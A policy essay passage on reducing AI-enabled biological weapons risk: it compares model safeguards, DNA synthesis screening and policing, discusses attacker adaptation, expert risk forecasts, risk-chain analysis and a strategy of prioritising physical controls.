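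One alternative it suggested has three stages. The government decides where to invest in defences, the attacker sees those choices and picks the most promising route, and the government responds with whatever its investments have made available. An investment is then worth only what it achieves after the attacker has reacted to it.

If people stopped by screening switch to a route that avoids it, many more attempts can get through. In the example where a quarter of attempts avoid screening, 50 attempts remain after the model safeguards. Of these, 12.5 avoid screening, and screening stops 30 of the other 37.5. If half of the people behind those 30 attempts then tried again by a route that avoids screening, the number of attempts that also got past the police would rise from 14 to 24.5.

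A badly drawn rule can encourage people to find ways around it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which also produced commercially useful traits but fell outside the definition. A compute threshold similarly gives AI developers a reason to find methods that need less computation.

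Assuming that attackers adapt perfectly is as unrealistic as assuming that they never adapt. Aum Shinrikyo chose a strain of anthrax that was practically harmless to people, so it clearly did not take the best available route. Lone attackers often know little about which suppliers screen orders or how the police work. States and well-funded groups can investigate the defences first, so estimates based on fixed coverage are least reliable for them.

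### What experts expect from two controls together

Nobody has measured how well model safeguards and synthesis screening work in combination. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, instead asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

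In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, frontier models were closed and protected against jailbreaks and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

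On those figures, the measures together would remove about two-thirds of the total risk and nearly 90% of the increase caused by AI. The result supports using both kinds of control, but it is less encouraging for current policy because governments have required neither closed frontier models nor screening in all major economies. The first requirement would keep people from using open weights to get around controls on the newest models, and the second would keep them from getting around screening through many foreign suppliers.

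These are also beliefs, and the same experts misjudged how fast AI would improve. Most did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The general forecasters gave similar answers about risk, which is somewhat reassuring because the Forecasting Research Institute later found that such forecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices more accurately than specialists did.

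### Tracing the whole risk chain

A regulator without reliable numbers can still ask which barriers its rules depend on. Wang and colleagues call the sequence of actions that leads to a harm a risk chain. In their case study of a biological weapon, someone with a malicious or irresponsible intention forms an idea, turns it into data such as a genome, and makes a living agent from the data. The person then has to grow, test and disperse it.

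At each stage, constraints make progress difficult. Some are physical, such as access to a laboratory, some are economic, such as the cost of materials, and some concern knowledge. They often overlap, because a person who lacks a skill may have to pay an expert. Wang and colleagues propose three steps for examining them:

1. Identify the constraints at each stage, including both deliberate controls and ordinary difficulties.
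2. Work out which constraints the existing rules rely on.
3. Assess how AI could weaken or get around those constraints.

They describe three ways AI could do this. Each affects either a control's coverage or the number of attempts. AI could merge several stages into one, so a control at a stage that people now skip would lose its coverage. It could find ways to use materials that nobody restricts, which would also lower coverage. Or it could make the work faster and cheaper, so that more people try and those who fail can try again.

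Applied to biology, the framework suggests that AI could weaken some controls more than others. Laboratory licensing depends mainly on physical constraints, which Wang and colleagues think will probably survive even if AI spreads knowledge widely. Removing details from published papers, as American advisers proposed for the H5N1 studies, depends on readers being unable to work out the missing parts, so a capable model could undermine it.

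Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules on uses and consequences to rules on models. They would make an exception if rules that don't single out the technology are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of a rule on models outweigh its drawbacks. They suggest that biological weapons may be such a case. Attribution is the hardest condition to meet, because it depends on how much models add to what an attacker could do without them.

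*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also calls for analysing the whole chain instead of only testing what models know. It would focus on AI developed for biology rather than all general-purpose models. That would spare most developers, but it could miss a general agent that operates a specialised tool. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that the riskiest systems may simply link ordinary-looking steps, such as searching, designing and troubleshooting, while traditional oversight has often examined only parts of the chain.

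### Safeguards against misuse and accidents

Wang and colleagues' risk chain begins with an intention, so it doesn't fit accidents well. CSET's map of safeguards uses the same broad stages for a malicious actor and an honest researcher. The table simplifies that map by placing each safeguard under the danger it mainly addresses.

| Stage | Deliberate misuse | Laboratory accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the idea | Surveillance and tracing, to deter attackers | |
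| Planning and design | Limits on AI models and who may use them | Safety training for researchers |
| Funding | | Safety conditions on grants |
| Obtaining materials | Tracking risky materials and checking buyers | Tracking risky materials and checking recipients |
| Laboratory work and release | Customer checks by laboratories that work for hire; police and intelligence work | Containment, trained staff and reporting of failures |
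| Spread | Surveillance, medical treatments and secure supplies | The same measures |

Model safeguards, screening and the police don't stop an honest researcher, so the formula needs different terms for accidents. N would be the number of dangerous experiments, and the relevant controls would be funding review, containment and training. CSET concludes that policymakers should specify which scenario a rule is meant to address before choosing it.

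CSET also argues that a safeguard shouldn't be rejected just because it is incomplete. A list of dangerous agents misses new ones, but still reduces risk compared with having no oversight. The formula supports this, since even a control that stops 20% of attempts lowers the total by a fifth. It doesn't show whether that reduction justifies the burden on legitimate research.

### Physical controls first

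One strategy is to control the physical steps first and restrict models only where there is a specific reason to. Dean Ball also prefers physical controls, but this strategy leaves more room for rules on models. Governments would first require DNA screening and monitor specialised equipment and hazardous materials. These measures would still work if a model's safeguards failed or its weights were public, as long as attackers still needed the materials.

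Restrictions on models would then depend on how much risk developers or regulators had demonstrated and whether a mistake could be reversed. Developers would therefore face the lightest requirements for offering ordinary access to a model on their computers, and would have to pass a stricter test before publishing its weights. If a new model looked dangerous, vaccine researchers and other defenders could get it first, and general release would follow once protections were ready.

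Supporters also worry about concentrated power. If only governments and a few companies could use the best models, everyone else would be less able to defend themselves and would have less warning of what the models could do. A company might also keep using a model internally after judging it too dangerous for the public. Supporters therefore prefer temporary restrictions to permanent ones and also want scrutiny of internal use.

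Requiring demonstrated risk before acting is the weakest part of the strategy. A laboratory trial takes months, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that assessing a model's biological risks can take weeks or months even without the compressed schedules common in cybersecurity. If developers publish a model's weights before the results arrive, they cannot undo the release, even if the model proves dangerous. For irreversible decisions, regulators would have to act on plausible evidence of risk instead of waiting for proof.

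The strategy fails if production becomes cheap, local and hard to see. Physical controls work because an attacker has to order something, visit a laboratory or buy unusual equipment, which takes long enough for somebody to intervene. If a person could make a dangerous agent quickly at home with ordinary supplies, screening would cover far fewer attempts and the police would no longer see the purchases that now alert them. In the worked example, the number of attempts that get through would rise from 7 to 36 if screening covered only a quarter of attempts and the police stopped 10% instead of 30%.

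Governments would then have few good options. They could rely more on defences used after an agent is released, which work however the attacker made it, or on much more intrusive surveillance of ordinary people. New restrictions on AI models would help only if the models attackers needed were not already public.

Biology has not reached that point, since attackers still need laboratory skills and large suppliers still have an advantage over benchtop machines. But *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) already considers sequence screening and customer checks insufficient on their own, partly because synthesis capacity is spread around the world and countries enforce rules unevenly. A government that puts physical controls first therefore has to keep checking what small machines can make and how much DNA comes from suppliers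 that do not screen. It also has to act before those checks show a serious problem, because new rules take a long time to introduce. The American screening policy of November 2026 will take almost a year to apply in full, not counting the years officials spent writing it.
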